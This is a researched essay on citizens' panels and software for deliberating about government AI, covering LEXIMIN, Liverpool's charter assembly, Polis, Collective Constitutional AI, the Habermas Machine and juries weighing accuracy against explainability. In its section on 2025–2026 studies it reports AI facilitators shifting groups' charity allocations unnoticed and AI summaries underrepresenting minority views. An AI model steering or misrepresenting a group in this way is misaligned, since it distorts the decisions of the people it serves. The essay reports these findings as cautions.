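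Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, built software called LEXIMIN that selects panels of realistic size from a pool of volunteers. Older programs fill the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seem unlikely to break a quota later. They are designed to find any valid panel and don't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. LEXIMIN assigns probabilities to whole panels that meet every quota. It sets these probabilities to maximize the lowest chance of selection any volunteer has, then the second-lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using them.

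A real pool of volunteers has too many possible panels to list. The software starts with a few, works out the fairest probabilities for choosing among them, and adds whichever new panel would improve the result most. It repeats this until no further panel would help. On an ordinary computer, this took between a second and about an hour.

The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older program, using data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal draw would have given each of them a 6.4 percent chance. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while the lowest chance with LEXIMIN was 2.6 percent. The older program came close to excluding someone in nine of the ten assemblies. It most disadvantaged people with several traits that were common among the volunteers. In a pool like Liverpool's, that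 might be a male graduate from the city itself. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

Volunteers can also check the draw for themselves. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits live. A volunteer whose name appeared on 47 of the panels could see that she had a 4.7 percent chance of being chosen.

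But LEXIMIN makes chances more equal only among people who volunteer. It could not improve the chances of the Liverpool households that never replied, or of the four people who had never heard of AI and declined to come. Organisers may also have a good reason to want unequal chances. If the invented city reserved 10 of its 50 seats for welfare recipients, and 20 recipients and 480 other residents volunteered, each recipient would have a 50 percent chance and everyone else about 8 percent. That would be defensible, but the city should publish the figures and the reason.

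### Four days in March

The residents first had an hour's induction online or by telephone, then attended the two learning days. On day 1 the three convening organisations gave presentations, and residents walked between four stations to hear about local projects already under way. On day 2 an outside organisation, Careful Industries, gave a less technical introduction to AI. Residents at half the tables discussed its benefits, and those at the other half discussed its harms. Residents then designed their own AI projects.

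The two deliberation days took place a week later. On day 3 the organisers moved half the residents to new tables, because the evaluators had noticed an uncomfortable atmosphere at one table and thought everyone would benefit from a change. Some facilitators and residents resisted, but several residents later praised the move. Residents heard a presentation on risks, looked at charters from elsewhere and began drafting principles. They finished their drafts on day 4 and voted that afternoon.

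The Civic Data Cooperative's *Public and Patient Perspectives on Non-Traditional Health Data Uses* (2025) reports that residents wrote down 152 hopes and fears during the assembly. They also considered four cases in which public bodies linked health records to other data, in mental health, children's services, fire safety and education.

Different people made each cut between the first drafts and the final text:

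| Stage | Principles remaining | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, days 3 and 4 | About 80 | Residents, at their tables |
| Lunch, day 4 | About 40, then 22 | The Chair |
| Afternoon, day 4 | 12 | Residents, by individual ranking |
| Review after the assembly | 11 | The organisers, after comments from the conveners and residents |

Accounts of the first two stages differ. The evaluators counted about 80 drafts and wrote that the Chair had grouped and reduced them over lunch. Rempel counted 60 and wrote that "the Assembly team" had removed repetition and merged principles with similar meanings. Neither account explains how 12 principles became 11.

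In *The Community Charter on Data and AI*, Rempel (2026) credits the ranked vote with producing the principles. The vote decided which of 22 candidate principles went forward, but residents could rank only those left after the list had been cut from 80. Some residents did not understand how the list had been cut, and one table that had spent a long time on its wording was frustrated with the result.

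Merging drafts can remove their most useful part. Suppose one table in the invented city writes that the city must keep paying people while it investigates them, and another writes that it must treat applicants with dignity. A chair in a hurry could file both under "dignity". The panel would then vote for something that no official opposes, and would lose its one specific demand, that payments continue during an investigation. The Liverpool Chair had a lunch break to merge the drafts, and the merging took longer than planned.

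The vote forced few hard choices, since more than half of the 22 principles survived it. The evaluators suspected that some residents had supported principles from their own table, and suggested holding the vote earlier, before people grew attached to particular wordings. After the vote, the conveners' senior staff commented on the principles, the organisers refined the text, and residents saw it at a debrief. Nearly all of the 31 residents who answered the last survey were happy with the final version. One objected that nobody could enforce a charter without concrete targets.

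### How the organisers influenced the result

Beckett and Fryer-Smith considered the assembly very successful overall, but their observations show how its design favoured optimism about AI.

The speakers on day 1 were enthusiastic, and most came from organisations that wanted to use more data. The organisers had planned day 2 as a counterweight, but it was balanced rather than critical, and the tables that discussed benefits had little time for harms. The assembly first heard about more controversial uses of AI on day 3, and not in depth. By then, many residents had formed positive views. One resident had remarked on day 1 that speakers were "telling us more of the positives and less of the negatives", although another described day 2 as "very neutral".

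Before the assembly, some stakeholders feared that residents might not realise how widely public bodies already used algorithms and call for a return to purely human decisions. The evaluators credit the first-day speakers' positive attitudes with preventing this. But a return to human decisions was one of the answers residents could have given, and if the choice of speakers steered them away from it, the conveners influenced the conclusion as well as the discussion.

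The effect of the sample charters is less clear. Some residents found them reassuring, while others worried that they were relying too much on other people's writing. The evaluators concluded that the samples had not unduly influenced the outcome, because the final charter covered accountability and oversight more fully than the samples did and omitted some ideas that residents had discussed. This is reasonable evidence that residents did not simply copy the samples, but every table had them, so the evaluation cannot show what residents would have written without them.

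One of the omitted ideas was purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. The charter requires organisations to obey UK data protection law, which contains a version of this rule, so residents kept the legal protection but missed the chance to say what the rule should mean locally. In the invented city, a local definition might determine whether the fraud tool can use addresses that people gave when they registered with a library. The evaluators do not trace where the idea was dropped, so it could have happened at the tables, when the Chair merged ideas, or in the vote.

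The Five Safes is a framework for handling data safely that covers the data, the projects, the people, the settings and the outputs. A speaker who was supposed to explain it to the panel did not, so the Chair stepped in to explain it on day 3. The panel's charter includes the Five Safes, although the evaluators doubted that residents understood the framework beyond the general reassurance it offered. When a panel adopts an expert's term in this way, it endorses the term without adding to what it means.

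Facilitators made a difference too. At least one encouraged a table to take a positive attitude. Others asked their own questions and ran out of time for the set tasks, so some tables had no list of principles by the end of day 3. Because the Chair also ran a table, nobody was free to notice when another table fell behind.

Residents rated the assembly highly. Of the 52 who answered, 50 agreed that the information was fair and balanced, and nobody disagreed. These ratings show that residents felt respected, which matters, but they can't easily judge whether a briefing was balanced if they don't know what it left out. Their ratings of their own knowledge also need caution. Before the assembly, 35 of the 52 would have put their knowledge of AI in the lowest two of five categories, and afterwards nobody did. Yet when the evaluators asked residents to explain what AI was, only about seven of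 31 gave a reasonable definition.

### How residents' opinions changed

The evaluators asked residents to rate the overall effect they expected AI to have on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Before the assembly, 10 of the 36 who gave a rating chose 8 or higher, compared with 28 of 45 afterwards. The number who chose 3 or lower also rose, from one to three, so opinion became somewhat more divided as well as more favourable.

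The two surveys did not cover exactly the same people. The evaluators could follow 28 residents individually. Of these, 14 became more positive, five stayed the same, three became more negative, and six had started without an opinion. If residents had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about once in 80 times.

The shift is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Residents may have learned that AI was already useful in local hospitals and reasonably changed their minds. They may also have responded to enthusiastic speakers who went first. Rempel herself lists "positive bias" among the assembly's difficulties, both in the materials and in what residents then said. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have needed a second group that heard the same evidence in a different order.

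### Learning alone and deciding together

Organisers must also decide how much members should learn individually and how much in a group. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) compared the two with 43 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. Thirty-one worked in eight small groups, and 12 worked one-on-one with a researcher. Some participants were job counsellors, some were jobseekers, and the rest were members of the public.

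They considered a system much like the invented city's fraud tool. A company had built software for Austria's public employment agency that predicted a job-seeker's chance of finding work from their work history and traits such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors would have used the score to help decide what support to offer, and could have overruled it if they gave a reason. The agency never used the software on real cases, and the project went on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections.

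Participants first read a mock newspaper article that gave arguments for and against the system. They said whether they would deploy it, how well they understood it and how confident they were. They then received a few basic cards from a set of 36, each answering one question, such as who operates the system. The cards covered the data, the technical details, how staff would use the system and the reasons for introducing it. Participants could ask for more detailed cards at any time.

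Participants were then asked four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could correct his data, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would receive and whether he could appeal. Each group then had 10 minutes to agree on whether the agency should deploy the system, and could attach conditions. Finally, all participants reported their own decision again. Those in groups used anonymous slips so that the others would not influence them.

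The cards helped groups reach a shared understanding and find arguments for and against the system. People who worked alone studied the cards in more depth and did better on the questions about Harald, but they missed having others to talk to.

The 12 people working alone had 20 minutes for the questions, while groups had 15. Eleven of the 12 also had university degrees, compared with about half of the group members. Because of these differences, the results do not show that groups understand AI less well. The researchers recruited through organisations and personal contacts instead of a lottery, and they treat the study as a close look at how people reason rather than a measurement of the wider public.

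Even so, the findings suggest that members should first study the facts alone and then debate them together. In Liverpool, reading before the assembly was optional, and residents got most of their information from speakers, some of whom used crowded slides. With a set of cards, a member who wants to know what happens to an applicant's rent during an investigation can look it up without waiting for a speaker to mention it. Somebody still has to write the cards, so critics of the tool and people who have been through an investigation should help choose the questions the cards answer.

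### Asking about the value conflict directly

A panel in the invented city could avoid some of Liverpool's problems if it started with a decision the city has to make. The organisers could ask how many more honest people the city may investigate to find one more wrongful claim, rather than what a trustworthy fraud tool looks like. Each member would write down a limit before learning that moving from setting B to setting A means investigating about 8.6 more honest people for each extra wrongful claim found. Members who saw the city's figure first might treat it as normal and adjust their answers to it.

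The way organisers present the numbers also affects how members see the tool. With setting A, 90 percent of honest applicants are never investigated, but 80 percent of the people investigated are honest. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the tool sound careful and the second makes it sound reckless, so members need both, along with the actual numbers of people.

A direct question also prevents members from agreeing only on words. People can rank "protect privacy" and "prevent fraud" equally highly without noticing that the city sometimes has to choose between them. Having to name a number makes that choice harder to avoid.

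The organisers should first ask whether the city should use the AI tool at all, and members who reject every option need a way to record that.

Changing the timetable would help reduce the influence of enthusiastic opening speakers. Supporters and critics could speak on the same morning, with half the members hearing the critics first. If the two halves then voted differently, the city would have reason to suspect that the order had influenced them, although with 25 people in each half, a small difference could be due to chance. Members could also write their own drafts before seeing charters from elsewhere, then use those charters to look for gaps.

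The city should also keep every draft and publish a record of what happened to each one. Before the vote, the members who wrote a principle could check whether a merged version keeps their meaning, and keep theirs separate if it doesn't. This would take longer than a lunch break, so organisers would need to leave at least an evening between drafting and voting.

The answer to a direct question about a fraud threshold applies to only one tool and may need revising when the tool changes, whereas Liverpool's principles can apply to a hospital, a fire service or a school. A city with dozens of AI systems could not convene 50 people for four days to discuss each one. It would have to reserve such panels for systems that can do serious harm, such as stopping someone's income, and rely on general principles for the others.

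## Using software to gather and combine citizens' judgements

In-person panels are slow, small and expensive, so a city can hold them for only a few of its AI systems. Other forms of public consultation about an algorithm can take even longer. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how American patients, advocates and experts helped revise the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

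With suitable software, hundreds or thousands of residents could take part from home. This would especially help small minorities. Refugees who make up 1 percent of a city would probably be missing from a panel of 50, but 1,000 randomly chosen participants would include about ten. According to *Habermolt* (2026), AI can combine far more opinions than a human facilitator could, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

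### How Polis works

Polis is a free web application for collecting and mapping opinions, in development since 2012. Governments have used it, most famously in Taiwan. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), its developers, describe the method in *Polis*:

1. The organisers write an open question, such as "What worries you about software that checks welfare applications?", and add a few statements to start things off.
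2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Moderators may remove statements that are abusive or off-topic.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
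4. A statistical method called principal components analysis turns the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together. The software then divides the map into between two and five opinion groups.
5. The software scores each statement by its support across the groups, and organisers can rank the statements by this score.

To calculate the score, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

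score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes gives a statement without votes an estimate of one half, and stops a few early votes from pushing a statement to the top. If three people in a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 80 percent rather than 100 percent.

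Suppose the invented city's residents form two groups and vote on two statements. Statement X is "The city should investigate everyone with a high score", and statement Y is "The city should tell people why it is investigating them".

| | Group 1 (20 votes) | Group 2 (10 votes) | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 18 agree: 19/22 = 0.864 | 4 agree: 5/12 = 0.417 | 22 of 30 | 0.36 |
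| Statement Y | 13 agree: 14/22 = 0.636 | 7 agree: 8/12 = 0.667 | 20 of 30 | 0.42 |

Statement X has more support overall, but statement Y ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it. In an ordinary vote, group 1 could win just because it is larger. Small and colleagues designed the score to help protect minorities from being outvoted in this way.

But the score only protects minorities that the software has identified as groups, and the software groups people by their votes, not their circumstances. Suppose 1,000 residents take part and the software finds two groups of 500. All 50 welfare recipients are in the second group because they vote like their neighbours on most topics. In each group, 450 people agree that the city may stop welfare payments during an investigation. The 50 who disagree in the second group are the welfare recipients. The statement scores 0.81, although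 every participant it would affect rejected it. To detect this, the city would have to ask participants whether they receive welfare and report those votes separately, as it should with a panel.

### The Uber conversation in Taiwan

In 2015, Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether and how the ride-hailing company Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants fell into two groups, one that favoured Uber and one that opposed it.

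Both groups nevertheless supported fair regulation and liability insurance to cover passengers. They also agreed on some matters when the wording changed. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. An ordinary poll with fixed questions might not have revealed this agreement.

The conversation was an imperfect guide to public opinion. The organisers recruited through interested groups and social media rather than by lottery, so nobody knows how well the participants represented Taiwan. The map's two dimensions also captured only about 28 percent of the variation in votes, so people close together on it could still disagree about a lot.

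Small and colleagues add that Polis works poorly for narrow questions and for ranking options. The city's choice between setting A and setting B for its fraud threshold is a narrow question, so Polis would be more useful at an earlier stage, to find out what residents care about and which options the organisers have overlooked.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a modified version of Polis to let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot.

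Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for training a chatbot, but a city that did the same would discard a demand only because its current software could not meet it.

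The voters formed two groups. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores across both groups until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles, so that they could compare the two lists fairly. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which therefore did not mark a natural boundary between agreement and disagreement. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

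Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, or constitution, to teach a model which responses to prefer. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The two models performed almost equally well in language and mathematics, and people who compared them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

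The experiment shows that developers can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It provides less evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An overseer in the city needs citizens' help with those conflicts, so a list of principles like this one would leave the caseworker with much the same problem she has now.

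*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, since either group could keep a statement out by not supporting it, but a minority within a group could not. For example, the invented statement that every welfare recipient rejected would have passed the cut-off easily.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements for a group to endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024, Science) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

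Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The software then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked them, criticised the winner in writing and ranked revised versions. This took about 15 minutes per question, and members never spoke to each other.

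To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member in each of 75 groups the mediator. None of the mediators was a professional, but they received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The machine wrote longer statements, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

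Opinions within groups also converged. On a scale where an evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous group scores 100, agreement rose by about eight points. In another set of groups, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. So the mediation had an effect beyond showing people what others thought. The researchers did not compare mediation with free discussion, so the results do not show that mediation works better.

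The machine's treatment of minority opinions was encouraging. They made up 29 percent of opinions on average and received 29 percent of the weight in the first statements, then 36 percent in the statements revised after members criticised them. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. But participants heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that misinformed opinions may lead to a misinformed statement. Residents using the machine to discuss the fraud tool would first need to see the figures for settings A and B, or they might agree on a rule without knowing how many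 honest people it would affect.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Collective Constitutional AI and the Habermas Machine used language models that are now several generations old. Studies with newer models give reasons for caution.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a live facilitator in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They put 879 people into groups of three, and each group spent five minutes discussing by text how to divide money between three charities. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where it went. One experiment compared three commercial models, and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

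AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred it. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they did not take part more equally. The facilitators also shifted the share that went to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred. The shifts come from an exploratory analysis, so other teams should try to reproduce them. Five minutes is also very short compared with a citizens' panel. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge an AI facilitator by how much people liked it.

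Another study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), tested whether AI summaries represent everyone. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions from people in the United States and had 18 language models summarise them. The models consistently underrepresented minority views, and the order in which they received the opinions affected their summaries. Because there were so many summaries to score, the researchers trained a separate model to do it, using 3,600 human assessments, and tested it on another 900. Its scores correlated with human judgements at only about 0.48, although general-purpose models did considerably worse.

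These results seem to conflict with those of the Habermas Machine, which gave minorities their full share or more. But that system worked with groups of about five people, chose drafts by predicting each member's reaction, and let members criticise the result. A city that simply asks a chatbot to summarise 3,000 comments would have none of these safeguards.

### Is voting without discussion deliberation?

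The anthropologist Janet Connor argues in *Computing consensus* (2026) that Polis's developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer can find in data, instead of something people achieve together. Connor describes a Dutch civic organisation that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader saw no real connection between the statements that the software had identified as points of consensus, and he believed that people reach consensus by talking in person.

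The developers don't allow replies because threads let individuals take a discussion off topic, and a few active writers tend to dominate them. Another reason is that voting takes little effort, so more people join in. Voting also produces a table that a computer can easily analyse, which Connor considers a sign that the needs of the software have shaped the idea of democracy behind it.

Connor is right about Polis when organisers use it alone. A participant who votes against stopping payments doesn't have to say why or listen to anyone who disagrees, so the process is closer to a poll in which participants write the questions. Taiwan's consultation process, however, also included face-to-face meetings where people could discuss the results.

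The Habermas Machine comes closer to deliberation, because participants give reasons and respond to a text based on other people's reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy. They also see an advantage in privacy, since people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. A welfare recipient might write about her investigation but not want to describe it to a room of strangers. The city might therefore collect statements online first and then give them to a panel that meets in person.

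### Does agreement across groups favour bland statements?

Almost everyone agrees that a city should treat people fairly, so a statement saying this would score well in any group. But if 90 percent of one group and half of another want the city to keep paying people during investigations, that statement scores about 0.45. A city that used the cut-off from Collective Constitutional AI would therefore keep the vague statement about fairness and discard the specific proposal about payments.

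A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as the software finds more groups, even if the level of agreement stays the same. If the same share of each group agrees, a statement needs about 85 percent support to reach 0.723 with two groups, but about 94 percent with five.

Language models can make the problem worse. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes experiments with Anthropic's model Claude on a Polis conversation about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers asked Claude to write statements that were likely to win consensus, and one of them was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Connor compared Claude's statements with popular ones by residents, who had agreed by 509 votes to 23 that officials with a connection to a project should not vote on it, and by 606 to 25 that the local utility should offer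 internet service to homes. Claude's versions left out these specific complaints about local government and business. Residents did not vote on Claude's statements, so it isn't known how popular they would have been.

The residents' statements are also evidence against the objection, because they show that a specific demand can be popular. Connor's figures combine all voters, so they do not show whether different opinion groups agreed. But in the Uber conversation, both sides supported the quite specific demand for liability insurance.

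Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who support these tools, warn that a system designed to win endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The software would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally between the clusters. Specific demands could still disappear, as they can when a chair merges drafts, but residents could compare the statements at each level to see where a demand was lost.

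*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) suggests also considering how much an issue matters to people, not just how many agree. Small and colleagues similarly planned to let Polis users mark statements as important to them. The city could also use the low-scoring statements to choose what the panel discusses. If the groups disagree strongly about whether to keep paying people during investigations, the panel should spend its time on that question rather than on points everybody already accepts.

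### Can an AI mediator shape the standards for AI?

If a language model drafts citizens' rules for AI, its developer's choices may influence the standards by which overseers later judge AI. For example, a model could turn "the city should not use this tool" into "the city should use this tool responsibly", and participants might approve the new wording because it sounds reasonable. Polis avoids this problem because its standard version uses no language model, but its organisers still choose the question, the first statements and which statements to remove.

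Tessler, Bakker and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and found no significant link between how far the Habermas Machine's statements leaned towards a position and how many people in the group adopted it. That is reassuring, but their test could have missed a small effect. The shifts that Parisi and colleagues found show that an AI facilitator can change a group's decision without changing how much its members agree.

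Human facilitators influence groups too, as the Chair did in Liverpool by cutting the list of draft principles over lunch. Organisers can test software by giving the same opinions to two different models and comparing the drafts, but they cannot test the Chair's cuts this way. However, if one model serves every table, its bias could push all of them in the same direction, whereas the biases of different human facilitators may partly cancel out across a large assembly.

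Developers can also make an AI facilitator easier to inspect by having it follow a readable rulebook and cite the rules behind each decision, as in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026). In two studies with 894 adults, participants' opinions moved only 0.15 points towards the proposals under discussion, on a five-point scale. An auditor could check whether the facilitator had followed its rules, but would need a comparison group to find out whether the rules themselves favoured one side. The paper describes the system as a prototype not validated for high-stakes decisions.

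*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for AI facilitation but says developers should test for false consensus and measure the quality of the deliberation rather than user satisfaction. It also calls for human oversight of the process. Who designs the process also matters. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to give the public a say in generative AI. They found the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

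A panel on the fraud tool could still use AI assistance, but the city should not let the tool's vendor provide it. Members should write down their positions before they see the AI's draft, and they should be able to reject the draft altogether. If the draft leaves out an objection to the tool, the member who raised it can point to what she wrote and ask the panel to include it.

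## What citizens have concluded about government AI

Panels in several countries have broadly agreed that AI should be transparent and fair, and that people should remain responsible for its decisions. Most of them discussed AI in general rather than a particular government system, so their conclusions would not tell the invented city's caseworker whether to dismiss a flag. Two English juries considered a narrower question, whether to choose AI that is more accurate or AI that explains its decisions. Their members agreed less, but their votes would be more useful to a public body that has to choose a system.

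### Panels in the UK, Belgium and Switzerland

The Citizens' Biometrics Council considered technologies that identify people by their bodies, such as facial recognition. It called for a law to define acceptable uses and an independent body to license them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recruited 50 people around Bristol and Manchester through an agency, which selected them for variety rather than by lottery (*The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, 2021). The institute also held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, because these technologies often affect them more. These groups suggested topics beforehand and commented on the findings afterwards.

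Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU governments. The organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot. They deliberately gave about a third of the seats to people under 26. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) contains the nine messages the members approved, which cover work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control of AI.

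In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, a university research centre, began its citizens' assembly by sending a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of those 177 by a weighted lottery. The members proposed, among other measures, a federal AI office and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

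The UK also had a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, held by Connected by Data, an organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI. Its staff member Tim Davies attended the launch of the Belgian report and wrote in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) that many of the nine messages resonated with the People's Panel's findings. He also noted that neither panel had attracted much media attention.

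| Panel | Question | Members and time | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English citizens' juries, 2019 | Should AI explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate? | Two juries of 18, five days each | Accuracy matters more in health care; explanation matters at least as much in hiring and criminal justice |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, UK, 2020 | What is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics? | 50 people, 60 hours of workshops | New law, an independent licensing body, no large-scale use until the law exists |
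| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should Europe focus on for the next five years? | 60 people, three weekends | Nine messages, including that AI should help people without replacing them |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | What do citizens expect of AI, and what do they propose? | 40 people, four days | 20 proposals by the organisers' count (the English text lists 19) |

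### The juries on accuracy and explanation

In 2018 the UK government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, to help write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Some of the most accurate AI systems are also the hardest to explain, so the ICO wanted to know how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The ICO and health researchers at the University of Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, which met in February 2019. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes the juries, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports their votes in full.

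The organisers advertised mostly on a job website and chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry from 451 applicants. They matched the jurors to the population of England on traits such as age, ethnicity and education, and as far as possible to a national survey on automated decisions. They paid each juror £500. The jurors first heard from four experts. One argued for accuracy, another argued for explanation, and two explained the trade-off and the law.

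They then considered four uses of AI. For each one, they could choose between three imaginary systems:

- System A was right 75 percent of the time, and people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was right 85 percent of the time. People could find out which factors mattered but not how it used them.
- System C was right 95 percent of the time but gave almost no explanation.

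The jurors voted anonymously. The last column shows how many considered it very or fairly important for the person concerned to receive an explanation.

| Use of AI | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

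These votes measure how many more mistakes jurors would accept to get an explanation. System B makes 10 more wrong decisions per 100 than system C, and system A makes 20 more. For strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors refused to accept even 10 more mistakes. For offenders, 28 accepted at least 10 more, and 15 of those accepted 20.

In health care, jurors thought a fast and correct decision mattered most, since a mistake could kill someone or waste a kidney. They reasoned that doctors could explain the decision later, and that patients could do little with an explanation because they could not change the medical facts behind it. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came out.

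Jurors saw more use for explanations in the other two cases. A rejected job applicant could challenge the reason or learn what to improve, and accuracy seemed less valuable because there might be no single best candidate. An offender could learn what to work on, and an explanation could start a conversation with the police. Jurors also worried more about bias in these cases, because the data came from human judgements rather than medical tests. But some jurors who worried about bias preferred system C, because they thought it would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

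By the end of their deliberations, no juror thought AI should explain its decisions in every context. Most also cared less about explanations where a human decision-maker would not usually give one.

### How far the juries' answer can be trusted

The two juries had the same evidence, witnesses and facilitators, and they voted alike on three of the four uses. But on job applicants, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three systems. A public body that had commissioned only one of the juries would have reported either a clear preference or none, depending on the city.

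The vote on offenders has no clear winner either. System A received the most votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors chose another system. If the eight who chose system C all preferred system B to system A, system B would have won a runoff by 21 to 15. The jurors did not rank the systems, so their second choices are unknown. A city that holds a similar vote should ask jurors to rank the options.

A more serious problem is that the trade-off between accuracy and explanation may not exist. The organisers chose the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model sometimes performs about as well as a complex one. If the city can buy a fraud tool that is both accurate and easy to explain, it doesn't have to choose between the two. The juries' answer applies only after somebody has checked that better explanations would make the tool less accurate.

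The witnesses also differed, which makes the medical and non-medical votes harder to compare. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity. For the non-medical cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

At meetings the ICO held afterwards, some professionals asked whether jurors would have voted the same way if they had imagined being the person whose stroke the system missed. But system A would miss more strokes than system C, which weakens this objection. The objection would matter if an explanation helped doctors notice a mistake in time, but the jurors had no figures on this.

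McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the results as ambivalence rather than a clear preference, and argues that the findings "might be otherwise". The kidney vote gives this reading some support. Thirteen jurors considered an explanation important, yet 33 chose the system that would hardly give one. They wanted both accuracy and explanation, and gave up explanation when they had to choose.

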